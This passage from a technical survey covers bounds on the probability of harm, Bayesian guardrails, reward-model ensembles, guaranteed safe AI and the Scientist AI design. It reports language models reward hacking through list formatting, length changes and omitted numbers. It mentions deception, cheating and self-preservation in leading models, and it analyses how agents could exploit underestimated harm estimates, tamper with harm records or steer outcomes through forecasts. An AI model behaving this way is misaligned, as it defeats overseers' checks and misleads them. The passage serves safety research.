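An engineer who needs at least 80% accuracy in every environment has to use the shape-only classifier, and one who can tolerate 65% might prefer the mixed classifier. Choosing by training accuracy alone would select the colour classifier, which has the worst guarantee. The limits hold only if the graph marks every mechanism that may change. If shapes also became harder to recognise, even the limit in the first row would be wrong.

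Bounds can also guide the choice of a policy. We can estimate from the data how well the policy already in use works, but the value of a new policy depends on outcomes nobody has seen. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) presents a method that picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across all models the analyst allows. The paper applies this method to pre-trial risk assessments of defendants.

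For example, suppose a hospital treats every patient over 60 and nobody younger, and half of the younger patients recover. If the analyst's assumptions imply that 45% to 80% of them would recover with treatment, the method keeps the existing rule, because treatment might do worse. If stronger assumptions narrow the range to 55% to 75%, it recommends treatment. As long as the true model is among those the assumptions allow, the chosen policy is never worse than the old one, apart from sampling error. In the first case, though, keeping the existing rule could mean that 30% of the younger patients miss a recovery they would have had with treatment.

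The gain from such a policy depends on how wide the bounds are. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) uses instruments to bound the effects of several treatments at once. Its policies were nearly optimal when the bounds were narrow. When there were no hidden common causes, methods that estimated the effects directly could do better, because caution was unnecessary.

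### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies how far an observer can predict an agent's decisions without access to the internal causal model it acts on. The paper assumes that this model matches what the agent has experienced. Several models can match the same experience and lead to different decisions in new environments.

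Suppose an agent wants as many patients as possible to recover. In its past environment, half the patients received a treatment, and 70% of them recovered, compared with 40% of the untreated patients. An observer who knows all this still doesn't know what recovery rate the agent expects if everyone is treated. By the simple bound from the previous section, it could be anywhere from 35% to 85%.

Now the agent has to choose between treating everyone and a second therapy that it knows would cure a fixed share of patients.

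| Share cured by the second therapy | What the observer can predict |
|---|---|
| Below 35% | The agent treats everyone |
| 35% to 85% | Either choice is possible |
| Above 85% | The agent picks the second therapy |

The paper's proof constructs an extreme internal model for comparing two interventions. The model fits everything the agent did and saw, so longer observation in the same environment can't exclude it. When an intervention changes what would have happened naturally, the model assigns the worst outcome under the first intervention and the best under the second, which makes the first look as bad as possible by comparison.

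Watching the agent in different environments can narrow the range. If it treats everyone when the second therapy cures 60%, its estimate must be at least 60%, and the range shrinks to between 60% and 85%. Richens and Everitt's theorem describes the limit of this process, in which an observer knows how the agent responds to every shift and only one causal model remains. A safety test covers far fewer environments, so there will usually be some decisions the observer still can't predict.

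## Bounding the probability of harm with a posterior over theories

An observer who can't predict an agent's decisions can still check each action before the agent takes it. A guardrail does this by estimating the probability that an action will cause a specified harm and blocking the action if the estimate is above a threshold. The true probability depends on how the world works, which nobody fully knows. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies whether a posterior over theories can provide an upper limit on that probability.

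### What an average can miss

Suppose several theories fit the data equally well, and one of them is correct, but we don't know which. If only the correct theory predicts that an action will probably cause harm, averaging the predictions of all the theories will understate the risk. The highest probability of harm under any of the theories is a safe upper bound, because the probability under the correct theory can't exceed it.

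Real theories are not all equally plausible. Suppose three remain, and an agent proposes an action.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.0060 |

The average forecast is the sum of the products, 0.0087, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1% allows the action. This forecast is correct given the learner's own probabilities. But if C is true, the action has a 60% chance of causing harm each time the agent takes it.

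Bengio and colleagues propose two more cautious estimates. The first is the harm probability of the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. Here that theory is C, so the estimate is 0.6. The second is the highest harm probability in a cautious set, which contains each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it by posterior. With α = 0.05, the set includes B because 0.09 is more than 0.05 × 0.99, but excludes C, which would need a posterior of at least 0.05. The estimate is therefore 0.02. If α is 0.01 or less, the set also includes C and the estimate is 0.6.

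### The bound for independent data

Proposition 3.3 of the paper supports the largest-product rule when the observations are independent draws from one source. It assumes a finite or countable list of theories, no two of which give the same distribution of observations. The true theory must be on the list with a prior above zero. Then, with probability one, there is a point after which the rule never underestimates the true probability of harm. The proof is short:

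1. By a theorem of Doob from 1949, the posterior of the true theory approaches 1. From some point on, it is therefore higher than that of any other theory.
2. Write T for the true theory and M for the one with the largest product. Then posterior(T) × harm(M) ≥ posterior(M) × harm(M), because T has the highest posterior. The right side is at least posterior(T) × harm(T), because M has the largest product.
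3. Dividing by posterior(T) gives harm(M) ≥ harm(T).

The proposition doesn't specify when that point comes, and the rule can fail before then. If the true theory has a posterior of 0.1 and a harm probability of 0.6, while a false theory has a posterior of 0.9 and a harm probability of 0.1, the products are 0.06 and 0.09, so the rule picks the false theory and reports 0.1. The time needed to reach that point depends on how much the theories' forecasts differ. In the earlier example of a fair coin, where the true theory had a prior of one in a million, its posterior takes about 150 tosses on average to equal that of the 30% theory.

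The condition that no two theories fit the observations equally well is harder to meet. In the earlier example, observation alone can't distinguish "X causes Y" from "Y causes X", yet the two theories can predict different harms from setting X. The rule could therefore keep choosing the wrong theory forever.

### The bound for any data

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. Without independence, the posterior of the true theory may not approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall very far. To prove this, Bengio and colleagues track W, which is one divided by this posterior.

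1. W does not rise on average. Take the slot-machine player from earlier, and suppose her machine is in fact generous. She gives "generous" a prior of 25%, so W starts at 4. She has a 60% chance of a win, which raises the posterior to 50% and lowers W to 2. She has a 40% chance of a loss, which lowers the posterior to 14.3% and raises W to 7. The average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 7 = 4. In general, each observation multiplies W by the learner's forecast probability for it divided by its true probability, and this ratio averages at most 1.
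2. A positive quantity that does not rise on average has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c times its starting value. This is Ville's inequality, from 1939. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a share. If the price had more than a 1 in 20 chance of multiplying by 20, an investor could buy the share, sell it if that happened, and expect a profit. But nobody can expect to profit from a share whose price doesn't rise on average.
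3. Setting c to 1/δ gives Proposition 4.2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

With a prior of 0.01 and an allowed failure rate δ of 5%, this floor is 0.0005. No floor that holds in general can be much higher. Suppose the true theory gives the first observation a 5% chance, the only other theory gives it 100%, and the two agree about everything afterwards. Then there is a 5% chance that the true theory's posterior drops to 0.000505 after the first observation and stays there.

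Proposition 4.3 uses the floor to bound the probability of harm, dividing the largest product by δ times the prior of the true theory. In the example with theories A, B and C, the bound is 0.0060/0.0005 = 12, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

The cautious set does better. It contains every theory with a posterior of at least α, because the total that the posterior is compared with never exceeds 1. So if α is below δ times the prior of the true theory, that theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ (Proposition 4.4). The highest harm probability in the set is then at least the true harm probability (Proposition 4.5). This holds for all times and all possible actions at once, so with probability at least 1 − δ, even an agent that searches millions of actions will not find one whose harm the guardrail underestimates.

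The theories no longer have to make different predictions about the data, so this bound also covers the two causal directions, but α has to be very small. Engineers don't know which theory is true, so they have to assume a minimum for its prior. The table gives the limit on α for δ = 5%. The set can contain at most 1/α theories, because every theory in it has at least a fraction α of the total.

| Prior of the true theory | α must be below | Theories the set may contain |
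|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.025 | about 40 |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | about 2,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000005 | about 20 million |

When α is below 0.0005, the set includes theory C, so the guardrail has to use an estimate of 0.6. The estimate of 0.02 came from an α a hundred times too large for the guarantee to hold.

### Pessimistic agents

The bound builds on work on pessimistic agents. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps just enough of its most probable theories to cover a share β of the posterior, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan whose worst expected reward under those theories is highest. This agent avoids trying new things, so it can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human. It tends to do so when the mentor seems likely to earn much more than the agent's own worst case.

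The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. The argument compares the true theory with a copy that makes the same predictions until such an event occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. Observations before the event can't distinguish the two, so the ratio of their posteriors stays fixed. If β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps the copy among the theories it considers. Every plan that would cause the event then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

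The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β) divided by the prior of the copy. If that prior is 0.001 and the designers accept a 5% risk, β must be at least 0.99995. The designers don't need to be able to describe or recognise the event, as long as the list of theories includes the copy.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's choices eventually earn at least as much as the mentor's would, and that the agent asks for help less and less often. To reduce the dependence on the prior, they suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first. The posterior after that period can serve as the new prior, and it may already give the true theory a large share of the probability. They acknowledge that nobody can compute the agent's decisions unless its theories are very simple.

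### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds on a slot-machine problem in which very large payouts are harmful. Each of the ten arms has a known list of ten random zeros and ones. An arm's average reward is the number of places where both its list and a hidden list of the same kind have a 1, and each payout adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with equal priors on all 1,024 possible hidden lists and favours arms with high expected rewards. If a payout exceeds a limit, set at about the average reward of a typical best arm, the machine explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode lasts 25 steps, unless the guardrail rejects every arm.

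They ran 10,000 episodes with different guardrails. One of them cheats by using the true hidden list.

| Estimate of harm used by the guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True theory (cheating) | Almost none at low thresholds, many at 10% | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average over theories | None at low thresholds, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true theory |
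| Largest product | Few | Low |
| Cautious set, α near 0 | Few | Low, since it rejects almost every arm |
| Cautious set, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early explosions reduce it |

With α in the middle of its range, the cautious set performed much like the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse, so this test gives little reason to prefer the cautious set. But all theories started with equal priors and every payout was informative, so the test may rarely have produced the case that motivated the bound, in which the true theory is improbable and is the only one that predicts harm.

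Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions at a threshold of 10%, because risk accumulates over steps. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of an explosion. Keeping the total risk to 5% requires a threshold of about 0.2% per step. With the cautious set, the allowed failure rate δ must be added to this total, so the overall limit would be about 10% if δ is 5%.

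In the experiments, the cautious set's estimate was at least as high as the true probability much more often than Proposition 4.5 guarantees. Each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, so the proposition guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. The successes came mostly from the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true 50% chance of an explosion, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. It is hard to underestimate the risk of an arm that almost never explodes, so a high success rate over all arms can hide failures on the dangerous ones, much as average coverage can hide failures in a small group of patients.

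### If the true theory is missing

The hidden list was always among the 1,024 that the agent considered. When the true theory is missing, the posterior may not settle. Bengio and colleagues give an example that amounts to tossing a fair coin when the only theories are that it lands heads 30% of the time or 70% of the time. The posterior swings forever between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other. For independent data, they suggest replacing the true theory in the proposition with the theories that have the lowest relative entropy. Those theories forecast the observations best, but they may still understate the harm.

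The unsigned forum note *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that engineers can't check this premise without showing that the system's picture of the world is adequate, which is the safety problem they started with. The objection is strong for systems that act in the open world but weaker for narrow problems where engineers can list every possibility.

The guarantee can survive in a weaker form when the theories are only approximately right, although the note claims it has no fallback in that case. Suppose some theory on the list never understates the harm and always gives the data at least a hundredth of the probability that the truth gives them. The same argument then gives a lower bound on that theory's posterior, at a hundredth of the usual level. How long a theory stays within that factor of 100 depends on the size of its error. If it incurs an extra 0.01 of log loss per observation,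 then after 1,000 observations the probability it gives the data is lower than the truth's by a factor of about 22,000. But if a coin lands heads 50.5% of the time and the nearest theory puts the chance at 50%, the extra loss is only 0.00005 per toss, and after 1,000 tosses the theory's probability for the data is only about 5% lower on average.

### Computing the cautious set

Nobody can compute the exact posterior over theories rich enough to describe the world. Bengio and colleagues hope to train networks to approximate it, which earlier work on causal structures and language models suggests is feasible. They hope to find cautious theories in a similar way, but note that this is much harder than approximating the posterior. Sampling can easily miss an improbable theory. If a theory has a posterior of 0.0005, ten exact draws from the posterior have a 0.5% chance of including it, and raising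 that chance to 95% would take about 6,000 draws.

The guarantee that searching gains the agent nothing also depends on exact posteriors. If a network estimates the harm, it will underestimate the harm of some actions, and an agent that benefits from those actions may learn to find them. The paper lists correcting for such errors as an open problem. Another is deriving bounds that need only partial explanations of the data, since a complete theory of the world is too large to compute with.

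### If the record of harm is wrong

Each theory has to give a probability of harm, which requires a definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues want people to define it in ordinary language and to treat each possible interpretation as a separate theory. The cautious set would then use the strictest interpretation that remains plausible. How to turn such language into something with a probability is still an open question.

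The data may also contain records of harm instead of harm itself. As long as the recording works, the theories "the record shows harm when harm has occurred" and "the record shows harm when someone has entered it" fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their posteriors stays at its prior value. A small enough α therefore keeps both in the cautious set. If tampering with the record also counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

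It may not block later ones. Once a record has been falsified, the data fit the second theory better, so the posterior of the first falls, perhaps sharply.

### Whether caution leaves anything permitted

Cohen and Hutter's argument about the copied theory also applies to harmless new actions. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.01, and a copy that predicts disaster the first time the agent presses a certain button has a prior of 0.001. Until someone presses it, the odds between them stay at 10 to 1. Once the data have ruled out every other theory, the true theory has a posterior of 91% and the copy has 9%. The cautious set contains the copy unless α is above 0.09, but a 5% failure rate requires α below 0.05 even if the true theory had a prior of 1. The guardrail will therefore block the button forever, even if it is safe.

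Bengio and colleagues propose a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. If the mentor presses the button once and nothing bad happens, the copy's posterior drops to zero. This works for actions that the mentor can try safely. The first open problem they list is how much the guardrail would otherwise restrict the agent. A later guardrail, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), withholds a prediction only if issuing it would raise the estimated log-odds of harm enough compared with abstaining.

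### Pessimism over reward models

Researchers have applied a rough version of pessimism over theories to reward models, the networks that predict people's preferences in preference training. A language model trained for high scores may eventually produce answers that score well but that people would dislike, which is called reward hacking. A common defence is the penalty mentioned earlier for moving away from the starting model, called a KL penalty. Another is to train several reward models and use the most pessimistic score for each answer.

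*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine the scores of five reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The researchers used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement, and in some tests they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final quality by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Using the lowest score or subtracting the variance prevented reward hacking, but the plain average did not when labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, those two methods only reduced reward hacking, and preventing it also required a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and it hurt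 performance.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula connects the three rules. For scores r, it is

cautious score = −β × ln(average of exp(−r/β)).

This β is unrelated to Cohen and Hutter's. The formula approaches the average score as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks to zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula equals the average minus the variance divided by 2β. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 2 and the other two score it −2, so the average is 1.2.

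| β | Formula | Average minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

These scores are far from a bell curve. At β = 0.25, the variance rule gives −3.92, well below all ten models' scores. The lowest-score rule doesn't account for how many models agree, so a single bad model can cause it to reject a good answer.

### Errors that every model shares

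All three rules need at least one reward model that detects the problem. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and size, using five separate pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. In one test, a system used reward models to choose the best of several summaries. A larger reward model rated the chosen summaries above the original model's output 85.3% of the time when the system used a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from the same pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from different pretraining runs. Taking the lowest score in an ensemble generally worked worse than the other ways of combining scores.

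Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that the whole ensemble shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, about 50% of its answers were formatted as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when the goal was factual accuracy. They suggest that training moves the answers far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Their results are more negative than those of Coste and colleagues, who used artificial preferences instead of human ones.

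The lists also show how an ensemble differs from a posterior. In the preference data, lists were about as common among rejected answers as among preferred ones, so the data gave little reason to reward them. A posterior over what people want should therefore still include theories in which heavy use of lists is bad, and a cautious rule would take those theories into account. The ensemble's five networks, all trained the same way, didn't represent that possibility. But a posterior broad enough to include it would probably also include theories in which many good but unusual answers are bad.

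*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that an error shared by every judge can't be detected from their scores alone. If three judges give an answer 7, 8 and 9, its true quality might be 8, or it might be 5 with a shared error adding 3 points to each score. The scores and the disagreement between judges are the same in both cases, so detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as a checked answer to a mathematics problem.

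Shared errors also limit the value of adding judges. J judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. Afrin and Shihab found that four real judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

In their comparison of six ways to use five judges, none clearly chose better answers than the plain average. The test was weak because the model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right. They also derived a guaranteed limit on how much searching can inflate the scores. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was valid but too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would require about 100,000 pairs.

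### Penalising unfamiliar answers

If all the reward models can be wrong together, a system can measure how unusual an answer is instead of how much the models disagree. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, and the system subtracts these errors from the reward. The table shows the share of correct answers when the system picks from up to 512 candidates. Each cell gives the best result at any number of candidates, then the result at 512.

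| Test | Reward only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty's training data came only from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On the other two tests, the system did best when it picked the most ordinary answer without using the reward model. The penalty protects against a reward model's errors on unusual answers, but it can't detect when an ordinary-looking answer is wrong.

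Caution can also be part of the reward model itself. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes fine-tuning a reward model to give pessimistic scores. The language model then did better without a KL penalty than with one. However, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that most implementations still use the penalty as of 2026, and that many other ways of limiting the optimisation appear in one line of research but are dropped by its next generation of models.

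## Safety cases built on Bayesian and causal world models

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a whole system meets a stated level of safety. A limit on the probability of harm can make a system safe only if somebody defines the harm, builds the theories, computes the limit and keeps the system within it. Two proposals would base a safety case on a model of the world. Guaranteed safe AI checks a system's outputs against an explicit model, with a mathematical proof where possible. Scientist AI trains a network to estimate what is true and uses its estimates to block dangerous outputs.

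### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define the approach by three parts:

- The world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification lays down which effects are acceptable, for example that the probability of some harm must stay below a given figure.
- The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on such a limit with more computation.

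They argue that testing alone can't provide this. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers might, for example, become more aggressive once they get used to such cars.

Suppose a delivery robot moves at 3 metres per second and can stop in one second, covering 1.5 metres. The specification is that it never hits anyone while moving. Nobody can predict where a pedestrian will walk, but the world model only needs a top speed for pedestrians, say 2 metres per second. While the robot brakes, a pedestrian can come at most 2 metres closer. So if its sensors always detect people in time, a robot that brakes whenever someone is 3.5 metres away meets the specification, whatever the pedestrian does. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people this way, with a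 set of possible behaviours that the verifier must cover in full, much like a credal set.

The approach doesn't require anyone to understand the AI system. A proof may be very hard to find, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

### The gap between the model and the world

A person running at 5 metres per second would reach the robot before it stopped. The proof would still be valid, because it assumes that nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second.

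In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that dividing the task into a model, a specification and a verifier only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer to put that effort into working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) similarly advises extreme scepticism about strong guarantees in the near term.

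Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model can be inexact as long as it is true. If the robot's designers allow for the fastest sprinters, at about 12.5 metres per second, the model covers everyone. But the robot must then brake whenever someone is within 14 metres, so it would hardly move on a busy pavement. The dispute is about whether a model can be cautious enough to be true and still permit anything useful. One commenter on Ammann's post calls the hope of doing both "risible" for important safety properties, and another asks how anyone would write such a model of human psychology.

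Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies. The first is that the guarantee can account for uncertainty about the model. If the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a policy that the verifier has proved safe stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.1%, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000, so an agent that runs for many steps needs an extremely reliable model.

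They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is some evidence that a machine could have such a model, but not that people could extract and audit it. Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that an explicit model at least opens those assumptions to criticism.

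A disagreement about DNA synthesis shows how much a safety proof depends on its specification. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed formal safeguards for machines that synthesise DNA. Hatfield-Dodds took this to require proving that a sequence is safe for humans, which would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro replied that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would only have to be provably unable to make any others. That is far easier to prove, but the guarantee then depends on the board's judgement.

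### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The main programme testing these ideas is *Safeguarded AI*, which has £59 million from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific models and proofs to check other AI agents.

In November 2025, the programme cancelled its work on training specialised AI systems and moved £18 million to open-source tools for modelling and proof. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI systems were improving so fast that training specialised ones no longer seemed the best use of the money. Ammann now directs the programme. Its thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

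The method suits software because engineers can often state exactly what a program should do. The thesis cites seL4, a small operating-system core with a proof of correctness, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. AI could make such proofs much easier to produce, though that doesn't answer Hatfield-Dodds's objection. Ammann expects trust to rest more and more on the specifications and assumptions as proofs multiply, so people will have to audit those carefully.

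### Scientist AI

Scientist AI relies on a learned model of the world instead of one that experts write and check. Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. He explains in *Introducing LawZero* that he did so because of evidence of deception, cheating and self-preservation in leading AI models.

The non-technical overview *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. It proposes increasing intelligence while limiting the other two. In this design, one component generates ideas and a neutral estimator evaluates them. Robert Wiblin, summarizing an interview with Bengio, describes the change in training as a move from "What would a human say next?" to "What is probably true?"

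In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a partly formal safety argument for the estimator, which they call the Predictor. The Predictor takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior over causal models of the world.

### Recording claims as claims

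Ordinary language models learn to continue text that mixes truths, errors and lies. The Predictor's training data would instead present direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that somebody said it, with the source and date. For example, "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025: The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" is a true record of a false claim. "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, would become "Yoshua said 'Hello!'"

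Suppose 900 of 1,000 web pages about a supplement claim that it cures colds. A model that imitates these pages will repeat the claim about 90% of the time. The Predictor instead treats the pages as 1,000 records of who claimed what. If sellers wrote the pages and would have made the claim whether or not it was true, the pages are equally probable either way, so they don't change the odds that the supplement works. A clinical trial result that is 20 times as probable if the supplement is useless would then lower the probability that it works from an initial 50% to about 5%.

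The conclusion depends on what the learner believes about the sources. A learner who believed the pages came from independent, honest testers would treat them as overwhelming evidence for the supplement. The Predictor has to learn which sources to believe, for instance from how often similar pages were right about things somebody has measured.

*Safety from Honesty* lists requirements for this conversion of text, called contextualisation, but gives no algorithm that meets them. Mistakes in the conversion could be serious because the posterior gives every recorded fact a probability of 1. If a false claim enters the data as a fact, the Predictor can't learn to give it a lower probability. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues suggest protecting against such errors with data quality checks and more abstention.

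### Hidden statements that explain the data

A network trained only on these records might learn who says what without learning what is true. The design therefore adds a second network, the Explainer, which proposes hidden statements that could explain each record. If the record is "A claimed X", the Explainer must include "X is true" among its proposed statements. The Predictor gives each hidden statement a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities so that together they explain the data well.

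To answer a question, the system can also average over hidden statements, much as a Bayesian learner averages over theories. A user can inspect each statement and its probability.

The network's "X is true" could come to mean "experts would agree with X", which fits most data equally well, and nothing in the mathematics prevents this. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that the network should learn the ordinary meaning because one fact can explain measurements and claims across many languages, sources and dates, while a distorted meaning would need extra complexity to fit them all. They treat this as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether answers stay the same under translation and paraphrase. The argument is weakest where experts are wrong and no measurement in the data reveals it.

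### Training with no stake in the outcome

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training assistants to please people amounts to training them to "care" about the effects of their outputs, which leads to flattery and unintended goals. Rewarding accuracy can create the same problem if forecasts affect the outcomes they predict.

Suppose a system publishes the chance of a run on a bank. If it publishes 10%, customers stay calm and the chance really is 10%. If it publishes 99%, they panic and the chance becomes 99%. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the expected log loss is 0.33 for the first and 0.06 for the second. A system rewarded for its accuracy after publication would learn to cause bank runs.

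The Predictor's training excludes any such signal. It uses a fixed dataset, and developers may not choose between versions of the network based on what happened after release. Later events can enter the dataset for a future Predictor as ordinary observations. The current Predictor may still predict the effects of its own forecasts by treating each published forecast as an intervention. When several forecasts would each prove correct if published, as in the bank example, ordinary code around the Predictor chooses between them by explicit rules, such as preferring the one less likely to lead to harm.

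A mathematical version of this requirement uses symmetry. Suppose we swap futures that are equally likely under the prior, such as heads and tails in a future coin toss. If two Predictors differ only by such a swap, training must treat them alike. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove that the exact posterior has this symmetry.

One of their examples shows how much the requirement rules out. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's forecasts can influence which. A Predictor with the symmetry can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because any pull towards 5 needs an equal pull towards −5. But it can steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper doesn't analyse. The researchers also leave open exactly how the mathematical requirement relates to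 the plain ban on rewards for consequences.

### Withholding dangerous answers

Before releasing an answer, the system uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if it releases the answer and if it abstains. It abstains if releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a threshold α compared with abstaining. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by 0.70. With α at 0.1, the system withholds any answer that would raise a 1% probability to about 1.1% or more.

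The rule assumes that silence is the safe option, which may be false for a doctor who needs an answer in an emergency. Small increases in risk can also add up. Fifty answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by just under 0.1 could together raise its probability from 1% to almost 60%. The safety argument must therefore also assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the deployment's total risk within a set limit. The researchers say that developers must check or assume this for each use.

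### The central bound

With limited training the Predictor will only approximate the posterior, and some approximations could be dangerous. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a set limit, compared with always abstaining. They bound the probability that training produces one:

1. Sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior.
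2. In each band, find the share of dangerous Predictors under random initialisation, before any training. Call the largest of these shares R.
3. Let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within any band.
4. At every stage of training, the dangerous share in each band is then at most C × R. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it has the same limit:

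P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

If R is one in a million and C is 1,000, the probability is at most 0.1%. If C is a million, the limit is 100%, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

Neither factor has been measured, and according to *Safety from Honesty*, nobody can compute them directly in practice. Researchers could refute a proposed value of R by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not confirm that value. Sampling is also hard, because a randomly initialised network almost never has a loss low enough to fall in the bands where a useful Predictor would end up.

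| Premise or result | Status |
|---|---|
| The limit C × R follows from the definitions of C and R | Proved |
| The exact posterior has the symmetry between equally likely futures | Proved |
| Only the posterior minimises the training loss | Required of the design |
| Training gets no signal from consequences | Required of the design |
| A correct causal model is among the theories | Required, with an argument that language and code can express any known scientific model |
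| Hidden statements keep their ordinary meaning | Argued informally |
| R and C are small | Argued informally |
| With the exact posterior, the guardrail keeps total risk within the limit | Assumed |

### How rare dangerous predictors are

The argument that R is small applies to harms that need many coordinated errors. Suppose the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and seriously harming 100 users would take 100 wrong safety judgements per user. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 errors is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

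An appendix gives a geometric version that treats a Predictor's errors as an arrow pointing in a random direction in a space with one dimension per question. If the space has 10,000 dimensions and 100 of them matter for the harm, about 1% of the arrow's squared length falls in those 100 on average. The probability that at least 10% falls there is below 10^−313.

But a network's errors are rarely independent. Networks generalise by treating similar questions alike, so a mistake about one question tends to spread to others like it. If 1% of the Predictors in some band underestimate the harm of slow emotional manipulation, that fault could produce all 10,000 errors, and R would be at least 1%. Eisenstein and colleagues found such a shared error in their reward models, which all overvalued answers formatted as lists.

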